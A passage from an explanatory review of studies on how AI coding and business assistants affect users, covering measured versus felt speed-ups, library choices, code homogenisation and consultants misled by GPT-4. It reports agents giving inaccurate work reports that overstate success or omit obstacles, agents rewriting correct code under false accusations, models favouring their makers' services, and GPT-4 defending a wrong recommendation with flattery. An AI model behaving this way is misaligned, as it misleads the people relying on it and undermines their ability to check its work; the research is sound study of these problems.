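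Neither experiment tested whether reviewers miss more faults after an AI tool has approved the code. The closest evidence comes from the veterinary radiologists, whose reports followed the AI's flags more closely when the radiologists saw the flags first, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Assuming the same for software would be risky, because code reviewers often have to notice that something is missing.

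### Felt speed and measured speed

Developers can also misjudge how much time an assistant saves. In *The Perception Gap*, Walsh summarises an early 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks and the new ones took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have made no difference or slowed developers slightly.

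Later, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their working speed, and the median answer was three times as fast. The table shows what each result would mean for a task that takes two hours without AI, with "20% faster" taken to mean 20% less time.

| Source | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2025, measured | 143 minutes |
| Early 2025, developers' belief | 96 minutes |
| Late 2025, measured, returning developers | 98 minutes |
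| Late 2025, measured, new developers | 115 minutes |
| 2026 survey, median self-report | 40 minutes |

The late-2025 measurements probably understate the benefit. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 without it. Developers also found it hard to record their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran.

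METR therefore calls its new data very weak evidence for the size of any speed-up, though it thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It also doubts the survey, in which its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR suspects that its staff were thinking of the earlier gap between developers' beliefs and their measured speed. The 2025 experiment remains good evidence that experienced developers can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, though it is poor evidence that current agents slow them down.

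### When the developer is wrong

Sometimes the mistake starts with the developer. Suppose he tells the agent that its tracking page has broken the checkout, when the real cause is an outage at the payment company. A chat assistant that wrongly agreed would give him a bad answer, and an agent might also rewrite working code.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) shows that agents can damage correct work when users falsely accuse them of an error. Its test scores what the agent does to the files. Scoring only the reply would miss the damage, because a model can recognise that a claim is false and still go along with it.

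A developer can also ask for a change the code doesn't need. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) treats over-compliant refactoring (needlessly reorganising code to satisfy a request) as the coding counterpart of sycophancy. Most benchmarks for coding agents reward solving the problem but not leaving sound code alone. The paper also describes work by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, who found that agents often fail to notice when a request lacks necessary information. Agents recovered much of the lost performance by asking questions. In the tracking example, the missing information was who should be able to see an order.

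Obedience is harder to separate from sycophancy in programming than in conversation. Developers are entitled to organise their code as they like, and an agent that argued over every instruction would be tiresome. Under the test Li and colleagues proposed, an agent is sycophantic if it defers to the developer's view at the expense of the evidence, for example by carrying out a harmful redesign without mentioning the harm.

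Beginners may be least able to notice this. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices had to repair faulty machine-learning code with an assistant's help. One AI system inferred their misconceptions, and the sycophantic assistant was told to affirm their beliefs and never correct them. If a novice asked for the wrong method, the assistant supplied it. The researchers concluded that sycophantic assistants mislead novices, but the instructions they gave this one were much more extreme than a developer would normally give. Like the false accusations, this experiment shows how the harm can happen, but not how often it does.

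### Approving an agent's actions

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's usage data, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with at least 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's own account, describes this gradual increase as a sign of accumulating trust, but adds that some users may be changing the default settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the product.

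Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, up from 5% to about 9%. They may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble, which can be a better use of attention than approving dozens of harmless commands. But users can interrupt only if they are watching and recognise the problem, and the developer of the tracking page would have seen nothing unusual. The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who kept using the tool for hundreds of sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

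Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. That rate alone can't establish that developers defer to agents, because it doesn't show how many requests deserved refusal. A developer who approved 93% might have judged every request correctly if 7% deserved refusal, but would have been too cautious if only 1% did.

### What the final report leaves out

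Developers who check less along the way depend more on the agent's account of its work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went further than the records supported.

The researchers also studied 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated success. One agent tried to repair a program whose database tables were missing, and reported that its change ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code had discarded every instruction for creating the tables because each block began with a comment.

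Agents can admit to errors they didn't make when a user accuses them, so Yang and colleagues checked each disputed claim against the records. They left 56 others unclassified for lack of evidence. Their 37% figure comes from the separate sample, so it doesn't depend on a user having complained. The researchers still had to judge what the records supported, and they counted a report with one overstated detail the same as one that was mostly wrong.

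Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time, excluding the time the user spent between messages. Unchallenged claims may cause more work, because later work can build on them.

An assistant's report on its work can also mislead by omission. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays the company's summary that the models otherwise performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. More capable models therefore don't necessarily give more complete reports.

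Omissions can be harder to catch than false claims. An agent that can't reach the shop's database might falsely report that a test passed, but the developer can rerun the test and see it fail. If the agent instead leaves the test out of its report, the developer may not know to run it.

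## Which tools and coding habits assistants spread

The agent that planned the lamp maker's order-tracking page also chose a software library that her developer had never mentioned. Many developers don't specify a library, so if an assistant tends to choose the same one, that library can end up in thousands of programs. Researchers look for such tendencies by giving models open-ended requests and recording what they use. They also compare programs from before and after assistants became common to see whether these tendencies make software more alike.

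### Favourite languages and libraries

A library is ready-made code that a program can reuse, for example to draw charts or take payments. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library. All eight used the same three libraries most often: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it.

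This is better evidence of a habit than of a mistake, because a reference solution is only one good way to do a task. The researchers also told the models to use an outside library, although rewording this instruction made little difference. Each model used 32 to 39 libraries, which the researchers describe as surprisingly few, but the reference solutions used only 34.

Twist and colleagues also compared the models' favourites with rivals that were gaining stars faster on GitHub, the main site where developers share code and star projects they like.

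| Job | Models' favourite | Faster-growing rival |
|---|---|---|
| Working with tables | pandas, 58% of tasks | Polars, never |
| Running a web server | Flask, 88% of answers | FastAPI, 9% |
| Spreading work across computers | Dask, 52% of answers | Ray, 16% |

Popularity can't fully explain these preferences, because Ray had more stars than Dask.

The clearest cases of a poor fit involved programming languages. The researchers asked each of eight models to write the initial code for five projects for which they considered Python a bad choice, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly. Developers usually write such software in C++, Rust or another faster language. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model ever used Rust.

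When the researchers asked the models to rank languages for the same projects, their top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. A developer who asks for code may therefore get it in a language that the same model would not have ranked first.

Python can be a reasonable choice for a first draft because it is quick to write and easy to read, but the language of the first draft often becomes the language of the whole project. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier. Twist and colleagues also cite early evidence that coding agents use a wider range of libraries in established projects.

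### Services from the model's own maker

Some companies sell both a model and the services that the code it writes might use. Google, for example, makes the Gemini models and rents out storage and computing power. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models favour their makers' services, using a benchmark called VIBench. It covers 20 kinds of task, such as storing files or converting speech to text, for which several companies sell comparable services.

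A model might choose Google's services simply because they suit the task, so the researchers subtracted the average rate at which three other models chose them. These models came from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no known ties to any of the service providers in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its answers, compared with an average of 28.2% for the other three models, a difference of 18.8 percentage points.

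The researchers tested models both on single answers and as agents that built a ten-file project. They counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's because the companies are close partners.

| Model | Extra use of its maker's services, single answers | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | +7.9 | +18.2 |
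| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova-2 Lite (Amazon) | −13.8 | not tested |

Four models from IBM and Alibaba showed differences of 0 to 3.3 points.

The results for single answers are weak evidence of favouritism, because a model can lean heavily towards a company that didn't make it. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Google's services in 44.7% of its answers, almost as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The results for agents are stronger evidence. All seven models tested as agents leaned towards their own makers, and the largest gaps were much wider than the differences among the three comparison models.

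Early choices also tended to persist. Each project included four files for unrelated jobs, such as translating text or summarising results. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, 90.3% of the service use in the unrelated files was also Google's. In matched cases where the comparison models had also started with Google, they stayed with it about half as often. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was hardly more persistent than the comparison models. An agent that picks a company to store the lamp maker's photos could also pick that company to translate her product pages, which would make it harder for her to leave later.

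Listing the rival services in the request had no consistent effect on single answers. It removed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for Google but strengthened Nova Pro's preference for Amazon.

Catal and colleagues stress that their results are not evidence of intent. The results could arise, for instance, because a company's own documentation makes up more of its model's training data. They also measured only what the models chose, not whether anyone paid more or struggled to switch provider as a result.

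### Whether popularity feeds on itself

Sociologists call the tendency of early success to bring further success the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. Assistants could produce it among software tools in four steps:

1. Developers publish more code that uses a popular tool, so models see more examples of it.
2. Assistants suggest that tool more often and make fewer mistakes with it.
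3. Developers accept the suggestion and publish still more code that uses the tool.
4. The next models learn from that code.

The loop widens the leading tool's advantage only if assistants suggest it more often than its current share of use. If 60% of programs use one library and 40% use its rival, assistants that suggest the two in those proportions would leave the shares unchanged. But if training squares the shares and rescales them to total 100%, as in the earlier example of lamp themes, assistants suggest the leading library 69% of the time.

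The leader's share would grow from 60% to 65%, then to 71% and 78%, if half of developers left the choice to an assistant, the other half chose in line with the current shares, and each generation of models learned only from the newest programs. If nobody accepted the assistant's choice, the share would stay at 60%.

Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, provide good evidence for part of the second step. They had five models solve 3,011 programming puzzles in each of nine languages. DeepSeek-V3, the most successful, solved these shares on its first attempt:

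| Language | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Python | 80% |
| Go | 77% |
| Rust | 71% |
| C | 68% |
| Erlang | 24% |
| Racket | 21% |

In Erlang and Racket, the models often wrote code that did not compile. The researchers also had coding tools try to build 17 applications using six combinations of frameworks (ready-made structures for an application). The best-known combinations usually worked within three attempts, while less common ones often needed more than five or never worked.

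However, Gu and colleagues did not measure whether developers changed tools because of these differences, or whether any tool became more popular, so the third and fourth steps of the loop remain a hypothesis. Models' success in a language also didn't closely follow its popularity, since DeepSeek-V3 did better in Go and Rust than in C, which is more widely used. The large gap was between languages with plenty of public code and those with very little.

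A developer might avoid Racket anyway, because it has fewer libraries and fewer people know it. To find out how much assistants add to that disadvantage, researchers would need to follow what developers adopt over several years. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap.

### What Claude Code installs

The research firm Amplifying surveys which tools coding agents choose. It sells private benchmarks to companies that make the kinds of tools agents choose between, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents' choices matter. It publishes its prompts and results, so others can check them.

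For the first survey, reported in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Claude Code 2,430 requests that named no tool, such as "add user authentication". They used three Claude models and four new projects, covering 20 categories of tool. They could identify a main choice in 2,073 of the answers.

Some categories had a clear favourite. GitHub Actions, which tests and releases code automatically, accounted for 94% of the choices in its category, and Stripe for 91% of the choices for payments, although only 70 payment answers were usable. In 12 of the 20 categories, Claude Code often wrote its own code instead of installing a product, including for 69% of feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature on for some users and off for others.

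These figures measure what Claude Code chooses when the developer expresses no preference, not what developers end up using. They also don't show whether Claude Code chooses GitHub Actions most often because it is good or because it appears so often in the training data. Claude identified the choice in each answer, and a manual check of 50 answers found that these identifications were about 85% accurate.

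The choices depended on the project. Claude Code always chose Vercel to put JavaScript projects online, but usually chose Railway for Python projects. It sometimes asked about the developer's needs first when the right choice was less obvious, but only in 136 of the 2,430 answers (6%).

Newer models also chose newer tools. In one JavaScript project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used Prisma to connect to the database 79% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 always used Drizzle, a more recent rival. This conflicts with the simplest version of the feedback loop, in which the established tool keeps gaining users. Ong and Vikati suggest that newer training data explains the change, but Amplifying's later survey lists August 2025 as the training cutoff for both models. Developers who leave the choice to the agent may all change tools when they change models.

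Users may also change tools if they switch agents. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave both agents the same 60 requests across 12 categories and five projects. The agents had the same top choice in seven of the 12 categories, and in six of those seven it was to write custom code.

Two of the categories included products that the agents' makers had bought. OpenAI owns Statsig, which provides feature flags, and Anthropic owns Bun, which runs JavaScript programs.

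| Product | Owner | Chosen by OpenAI's Codex | Chosen by Anthropic's Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statsig | OpenAI | 27% of 75 answers | 0% of 75 answers |
| Bun | Anthropic | 13% of 30 answers | 63% of 30 answers |

Each agent often mentioned the other company's product without choosing it, so ignorance of the product doesn't explain the gap. Ong warns that differences in training data or documentation could produce the same pattern without deliberate steering. Testing models from before the purchases would help, because ownership could not have caused a gap that already existed.

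In one case, Ong asked for a faster way to run the project's JavaScript. Claude Code recommended Bun, then added that the website's server would still run on Node.js, which the project already used. A developer who read only the recommendation could have expected a bigger improvement than Bun would deliver.

### When the agent writes its own

In July 2026 Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the first survey's requests with Claude Fable 5. Custom code made up 21.4% of its choices, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5. The change was greatest for caches, which store recently used data for quick access. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did 57% of the time. When Fable 5 did choose a product, the strongest favourites had an even larger share than before. It picked GitHub Actions in all 55 usable answers in its category and Stripe in all 21 for payments.

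More custom code could make software more varied or more alike. If a thousand shops each have their own cache, a failure at one supplier won't affect them all. But if the same model wrote them all, many may contain the same flaw, and no supplier can fix it for everyone with a single update. Amplifying counted the choices but did not measure how alike the custom code was. It did find that all 16 of Fable 5's caches came with a note naming Redis as a later replacement.

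### The spread of seed 42

Surveys of agents show what they suggest, but developers may change or reject those suggestions. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) instead studied 61,565 programs that people published on Kaggle, from 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026. Kaggle is a site where contestants compete to make the best predictions from the same data.

The choice of random seed shows how far a coding habit can spread. Many of these programs use random numbers, for example to decide which data to learn from and which to keep for testing. A programmer can set a starting number, called a seed, to get the same random numbers every time. Any seed should work, but programmers have long liked 42, the answer to the ultimate question of life in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

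When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 42% of the programs that set a seed used 42. By May 2026, 91.9% did.

The share was rising by 0.315 percentage points a month before ChatGPT. Burtch's text gives the later rise as 0.92 points, but the table of results shows that this is the increase in the monthly rise. The later rise is therefore 0.315 + 0.918, or about 1.23 points a month, nearly four times the earlier one. The final share supports this reading, since a rise of 1.23 points a month would have taken the share from 42% to about 94% by May 2026, while 0.92 points would have taken it to only 81%.

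The timing suggests that assistants spread the habit, and Burtch found more direct evidence in the programs' comments, the notes that explain the code. Burtch trained a classifier to score how closely comments resembled an LLM's. Programs with the highest score were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than those with the lowest, after allowing for differences between contestants and between contests. The habit also extended beyond Kaggle. In a sample of machine-learning projects on GitHub, 42 appeared in over 70% of the files that set a seed in early 2026.

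For one contestant, 42 is normally as good a random seed as any other. But if thousands use it on the same data, many may split the data in the same way, and a lucky or unlucky split would affect them all.

### Similar wording, different methods

To see whether whole programs had become more alike, Burtch measured surface similarity and similarity of approach separately. The surface measure, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), counts the words in each program, including variable names, as well as pairs of neighbouring words, and gives more weight to those that few programs use. The measure of approach uses embeddings, as in the studies of stories, but from a model trained to find code that does a particular job.

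Burtch checked the measures on 25 artificial programs that combined five prediction methods with five naming styles. The table shows the average distance between programs, where a smaller distance means they are more alike.

| Pair of programs | Distance in word counts | Distance in code embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

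Word counts therefore mostly pick up the names, while the embeddings mostly pick up the method.

Burtch then compared programs from the same contest, after removing the comments and hiding the random seeds so that the use of 42 could not affect the result. From ChatGPT's release, the average distance between programs' word counts fell by about 0.0017 a month, from about 0.78 to roughly 9% below that by mid-2026. The distance between their code embeddings showed no clear change.

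That alone doesn't show approaches stayed as varied as before. The margin of error for the embeddings runs from a monthly fall of 0.0021 to a monthly rise of 0.0006, so the distance measured with embeddings may have fallen as quickly as the distance measured with word counts.

A second statistic, effective rank, gives firmer evidence. It estimates how many independent ways the programs in a contest differ:

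$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the total variation that lies in direction k. If programs vary equally in four directions, the effective rank is 4. If 97% of the variation lies in one direction and 1% in each of the other three, the effective rank is about 1.2, because the programs differ almost entirely along one direction.

Effective rank, a measure of variety, was about 33 for word counts when ChatGPT came out, and its monthly trend then worsened by 0.16. For code embeddings, it was about 25, and the trend changed little. The margin of error for the embeddings rules out a worsening of more than about 0.02 a month, so a large loss of variety in approach is unlikely.

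A small loss of variety is still possible. In contests where more programs had comments resembling an LLM's, the programs were more alike on both measures, though the difference was about half as large for embeddings as for the other measure.

The arrival of beginners who rely heavily on AI can't fully explain the change in wording, because the programs of contestants who had competed before ChatGPT also became more like their rivals' when measured by word counts, though not by embeddings. Programs became more alike in their variable names, their choice of libraries and the routine work of loading data and drawing charts, but not in the commands that run machine-learning algorithms. Programs that were already conventional converged most, while the most unusual ones remained about as distinctive as before.

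Similar programs may also fail together. Kaggle ranks contestants on one set of test data during a contest and on a hidden set at the end. Across 129 contests, Burtch found that scores tended to drop further on the hidden data when the published programs were more alike. This may have little to do with AI, because similarity varied mostly between kinds of contest and only a little over time.

### Within projects and between them

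Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, found no general rise in code similarity. They studied 50 long-lived open-source projects, half in Java and half in Python, and compared code from 2021, before ChatGPT, with code from 2024 and from 2026, by which time each project showed traces of coding agents. The Java code was less alike in both later years than in 2021, and the Python code showed no significant change.

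This doesn't contradict Burtch's result, because Marchezan and colleagues compared functions within the same project. Suppose one developer writes a project entirely in style A and another writes a project entirely in style B. If an assistant then rewrites half of each project in style C, each project contains two styles instead of one, but the two projects now have a style in common.

| | Before | After |
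|---|---|---|
| Chance that two functions from the same shop share a style | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that two functions from different shops share a style | 0% | 25% |

Code from different software shops has become more alike, even though the code within each shop has become more varied. A study that examined each shop separately would miss this convergence.

The comparison with 2021 may also be uneven. Marchezan and colleagues paired each function with its 20 closest matches from the same project and period. For 2021 they had about 20,000 functions per project, but for the later years they used only new functions, about 2,000 per project. With fewer functions to choose from, the 20 closest matches will usually be less close, so similarity could appear to fall even if coding habits had not changed.

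The numbers of functions for 2024 and 2026 are much closer. Between those years, the median similarity on one measure rose from 0.28 to 0.32 in Java and from 0.29 to 0.39 in Python. These medians pool pairs from all projects, so large projects count for more. When the researchers gave each project equal weight, they found no significant differences in Python.

### Specified and delegated choices

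Burtch suggests that convergence depends on what people tell the assistant. A contestant may specify an algorithm but not the seed or the variable names, leaving the assistant to choose them. These delegated choices converge on the assistant's defaults, while the choices people specify still vary from person to person.

This fits the Kaggle results, but they aren't a proper test of it because Burtch did not see what contestants had asked for. Another explanation is that contestants win prizes for better predictions, not better variable names, so they had good reason to look for an unusual method and little reason to change a default name even if they noticed it.

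Dong and Yakura's experiment provides better support. Metaphors became noticeably more alike only when the AI suggested them. Because the researchers controlled which part the AI supplied, they did not have to guess what people had delegated to it.

Delegation doesn't always lead to similar choices, however. When Alizadeh and colleagues let Codex choose the method for a data analysis, its choices varied about as much as those of human teams. Ong and Vikati found that Claude Opus 4.6 spread its choices across 14 tools for sending live updates to a web page. Delegated choices are likely to converge only if the assistant has a strong favourite, as Claude Code does for payments.

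Choices that people specify can converge too, because an assistant may have suggested them. A developer might ask a chat assistant which algorithm to use, then name that algorithm in a request to an agent.

If Burtch is right, convergence should spread from names and seeds to larger decisions as agents do more of the work. A developer who asks an agent to make the checkout faster, without saying how, lets the agent choose the approach as well as write the code. The VIBench results are consistent with this, since most models favoured their makers' services more when they worked as agents.

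The effect could also accelerate. Suppose ten libraries are equally good and developers who choose for themselves spread evenly across them, but an assistant picks its favourite 90% of the time.

| Developers who leave the choice to the assistant | Chance that two developers use the same library |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 75% | 50% |
| All | 81% |

The first quarter of developers to delegate adds only 4 percentage points, while the last quarter adds 31. Measurements taken while few people delegate a choice may therefore be of little use for predicting what happens when most do. By mid-2026, Burtch detected LLM-like comments in only about 17% of the Kaggle programs, although this method would miss people who delete or rewrite them.

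Differences between projects and between agents may also slow convergence. In 13 of the 20 categories in Amplifying's survey, Fable 5's top choice depended on the type of project, so developers with different projects won't all get the same tools. Agents also differ in which tools they choose most often. Kaggle is probably a poor place to look for convergence in approach, because its contestants have unusually strong reasons to stand out. Ordinary business software would be a better test, because its developers are rarely rewarded for originality.

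## Assistants in business decisions

A developer can usually replace a library they dislike, but a company that invests in the wrong brand may not find out for years. Even then, it can't see how the other brand would have done. Researchers get around this by giving managers invented cases with known answers, or by offering an assistant to some real businesses and comparing their profits with those of businesses that weren't offered one.

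### An experiment with 758 consultants

In 2023, the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and a group of academics ran an experiment on 758 of BCG's junior consultants. When the first results came out that September, there was almost no rigorous evidence on how generative AI affected professionals' performance, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) is the final version of the study. The consultants used GPT-4, the most capable model at the time, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do, but they are still useful evidence of how well-paid professionals treat good and bad advice.

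Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short training session on how to use it. Good performance could raise their bonuses.

About half of the consultants (385) had 18 tasks to do in developing a new shoe, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Graders scored the work at 4.4 out of 10 for consultants without AI, 5.7 for those with GPT-4 and 5.9 for those with GPT-4 and training. Consultants with GPT-4 also completed about 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster. Those who had done worse on an earlier task without AI gained the most.

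BCG reports that the ideas of consultants who used GPT-4 were 41% less diverse than those of consultants who didn't, and that editing GPT-4's drafts added little variety. Answers that departed further from GPT-4's draft also tended to rank lower for quality. Doshi and Hauser found the same trade-off between quality and variety in stories.

The other 373 consultants had to advise the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the conclusion.

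| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence and persuasiveness of the memo (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Across both GPT-4 groups, 65% of consultants chose the right brand, about 19 percentage points fewer than in the group without AI. BCG's figure of 23% is the same gap expressed as a relative fall (19.3/84.5). Because the researchers picked a single case that GPT-4 would get wrong, neither number measures how often an assistant misleads consultants in ordinary work.

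The bottom row of the table may matter more to managers. The graders who scored the memos didn't know which brand was right, and they preferred memos written with GPT-4 whether or not the recommendation was correct. The researchers estimate that GPT-4 raised the average score of memos recommending the wrong brand from 5.3 to about 7. Memos that recommended the right brand without AI averaged 6.0. An executive who judged the memos by how well they argued would therefore tend to favour a wrong one written with GPT-4 over a right one written without it. The 5.3 is rough because only about 20 consultants working without AI chose the wrong brand.

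### Why training may have backfired

The training took about 30 minutes. BCG says that trainers showed the consultants an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and warned them against relying on it heavily for this kind of problem. These consultants did worse than those who received no warning.

BCG wonders whether the training made participants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The trained group also finished nearly five minutes sooner than the untrained group. This could be because they checked less, but they may have learned to work faster with the tool.

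But the fall from 70.6% to 60.0% could be chance. If training made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about one experiment in twelve. The evidence that training failed to remove the harm is much stronger than the evidence that it made the harm worse. In the shoe tasks, trained consultants did slightly better than untrained ones. Perhaps a lesson in prompting mainly helps people get more out of a model, which is an advantage only when the model's answer is good.

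How the consultants used GPT-4 may also have mattered. Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, describes an analysis of 244 consultants who used it on the brand problem. About 60% talked to it throughout the task, 27% handed over most or all of the work, and 14% kept control of the analysis and asked narrow questions, such as the formula for a growth rate. The last group chose the right brand most often, but it had only about 34 members. The consultants also chose their own way of working, and someone who already knows how to solve the problem is better placed to ask narrow questions.

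### When consultants challenged GPT-4

Steven Randazzo, a researcher at Harvard and Warwick, and his colleagues studied 72 consultants. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* analyses what happened when some of them doubted GPT-4's recommendation and questioned it. Walsh summarises the study in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

GPT-4 generally defended its original answer, and did so more intensely the more it was pressed. It first added statistics and other information that supported the recommendation. If a consultant persisted, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. Further questions brought a mixture of all these tactics. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and sort the tactics using Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

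| Appeal | What GPT-4's replies did |
|---|---|
| Credibility (ethos) | Apologised for errors but treated them as minor, displayed calculations, or suggested that the consultant had failed to supply data |
| Logic (logos) | Added comparisons and precise-looking figures, and reframed the analysis to support the same conclusion |
| Emotion (pathos) | Echoed the consultant's wording, praised her judgement and spoke of "we" |

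GPT-4 told consultants that they were right but kept recommending the same brand. This flattery resembles sycophancy but does not meet the test proposed by Li and colleagues, which requires a reply to shift towards the user's view. A consultant who took the praise as a sign that GPT-4 had reconsidered could have missed that its recommendation was the same.

### Whether there were 72 consultants or 244

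Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that this study included 244 consultants, while Walsh reports 72. The most likely explanation is that 244 had access to GPT-4 for the brand problem (119 without training and 125 with it) and 72 of them tried to check its answers.

Walsh also reports 4,339 prompts from the 72 consultants. That would be 60 each in about half an hour, or one every 30 seconds, which hardly leaves time to read the replies. Across all 244 consultants, the average would be a more believable 18. In a January 2026 Fortune article, members of the research team reported nearly 5,000 interactions among the 244. The 4,339 prompts therefore probably include many from consultants who never challenged GPT-4, so the evidence about challenges would come from fewer prompts.

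### What the challenges can prove

The original experiment shows that access to GPT-4 led some consultants to choose the wrong brand, but not whether GPT-4's rhetoric caused this, because nobody used a less persuasive version. One plain sentence naming the wrong brand might have misled just as many people. To find out, researchers could give some consultants the same wrong answer without the extra statistics and flattery, then compare how many in each group accepted it.

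Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, raises two other objections, that GPT-4 was a dated choice and that the case may have no correct answer. The first is a good objection, since developers have changed how their models respond to disagreement. The second is weaker, because 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the answer the researchers had in mind.

Other models give in too easily when challenged. In the pricing study, Claude Haiku often adopted an implausible price under repeated challenge, and University of Arizona News (2026) reports that generative AI gave in to misinformed pressure in tests of seven models. The form of the challenge may explain part of the difference. Each challenge in the pricing study offered another price to adopt, whereas many of the consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its recommendation, and a model asked for a justification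 will usually write one. The models also differ, so this explanation is only a guess.

Standing firm isn't a fault in itself either. If GPT-4 had recommended the right brand, holding its position would have helped a consultant who mistakenly objected. Whether an adviser should change its answer depends on whether the objection is good, so a test needs both good and bad objections.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans chose their issues, did research in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. Experts who received coaching were still less persuasive than the AI systems, but they could match an AI system limited to human reply speed and message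 length.

This suggests that much of the advantage comes from supplying a lot of information quickly, which is also how GPT-4 first responded to the consultants' doubts. But Hackenburg and colleagues set up a persuasion contest, while the consultants wanted help with an analysis. The contest's results, like those of the fund-choice experiment, are better evidence of what AI can do for someone who wants to persuade people than of what an ordinary assistant does by default.

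### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed about 300 managers and executives a chart of recent share prices for the chip maker Nvidia. Each participant first made a private forecast of the price one month later, as Çelebi (2025) describes in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Half then consulted ChatGPT and the other half talked to their peers.

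Executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate than the ones they had made alone. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. Parra-Moyano and his co-authors suggest that ChatGPT's authoritative, detailed answers made its users too confident.

The result for accuracy is weaker than one might expect from 300 forecasts, because they were all for Nvidia's share price. Suppose the price is $100, and the average forecast is $108 in the ChatGPT group and $102 in the peer group. The peer group's average is closer only if the price ends below $105. One piece of good news about Nvidia could therefore have reversed the ranking without any change in how participants reasoned. To learn whether ChatGPT makes forecasts worse in general, researchers would need to test many companies over many months, including some in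 which optimistic forecasts were right.

The rise in confidence is more worrying, because it doesn't depend on what the share price did. Nobody can predict a share price a month ahead with much precision, and a chatbot's summary of public information contains little that traders don't already know. Executives who became more confident probably did so without learning much, as did most participants in Batista and Griffiths' number task.

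This may also explain why assistants made people more accurate in the experiments by Conlon and Schwardmann and by BIT, where the assistants could supply facts that people lacked.

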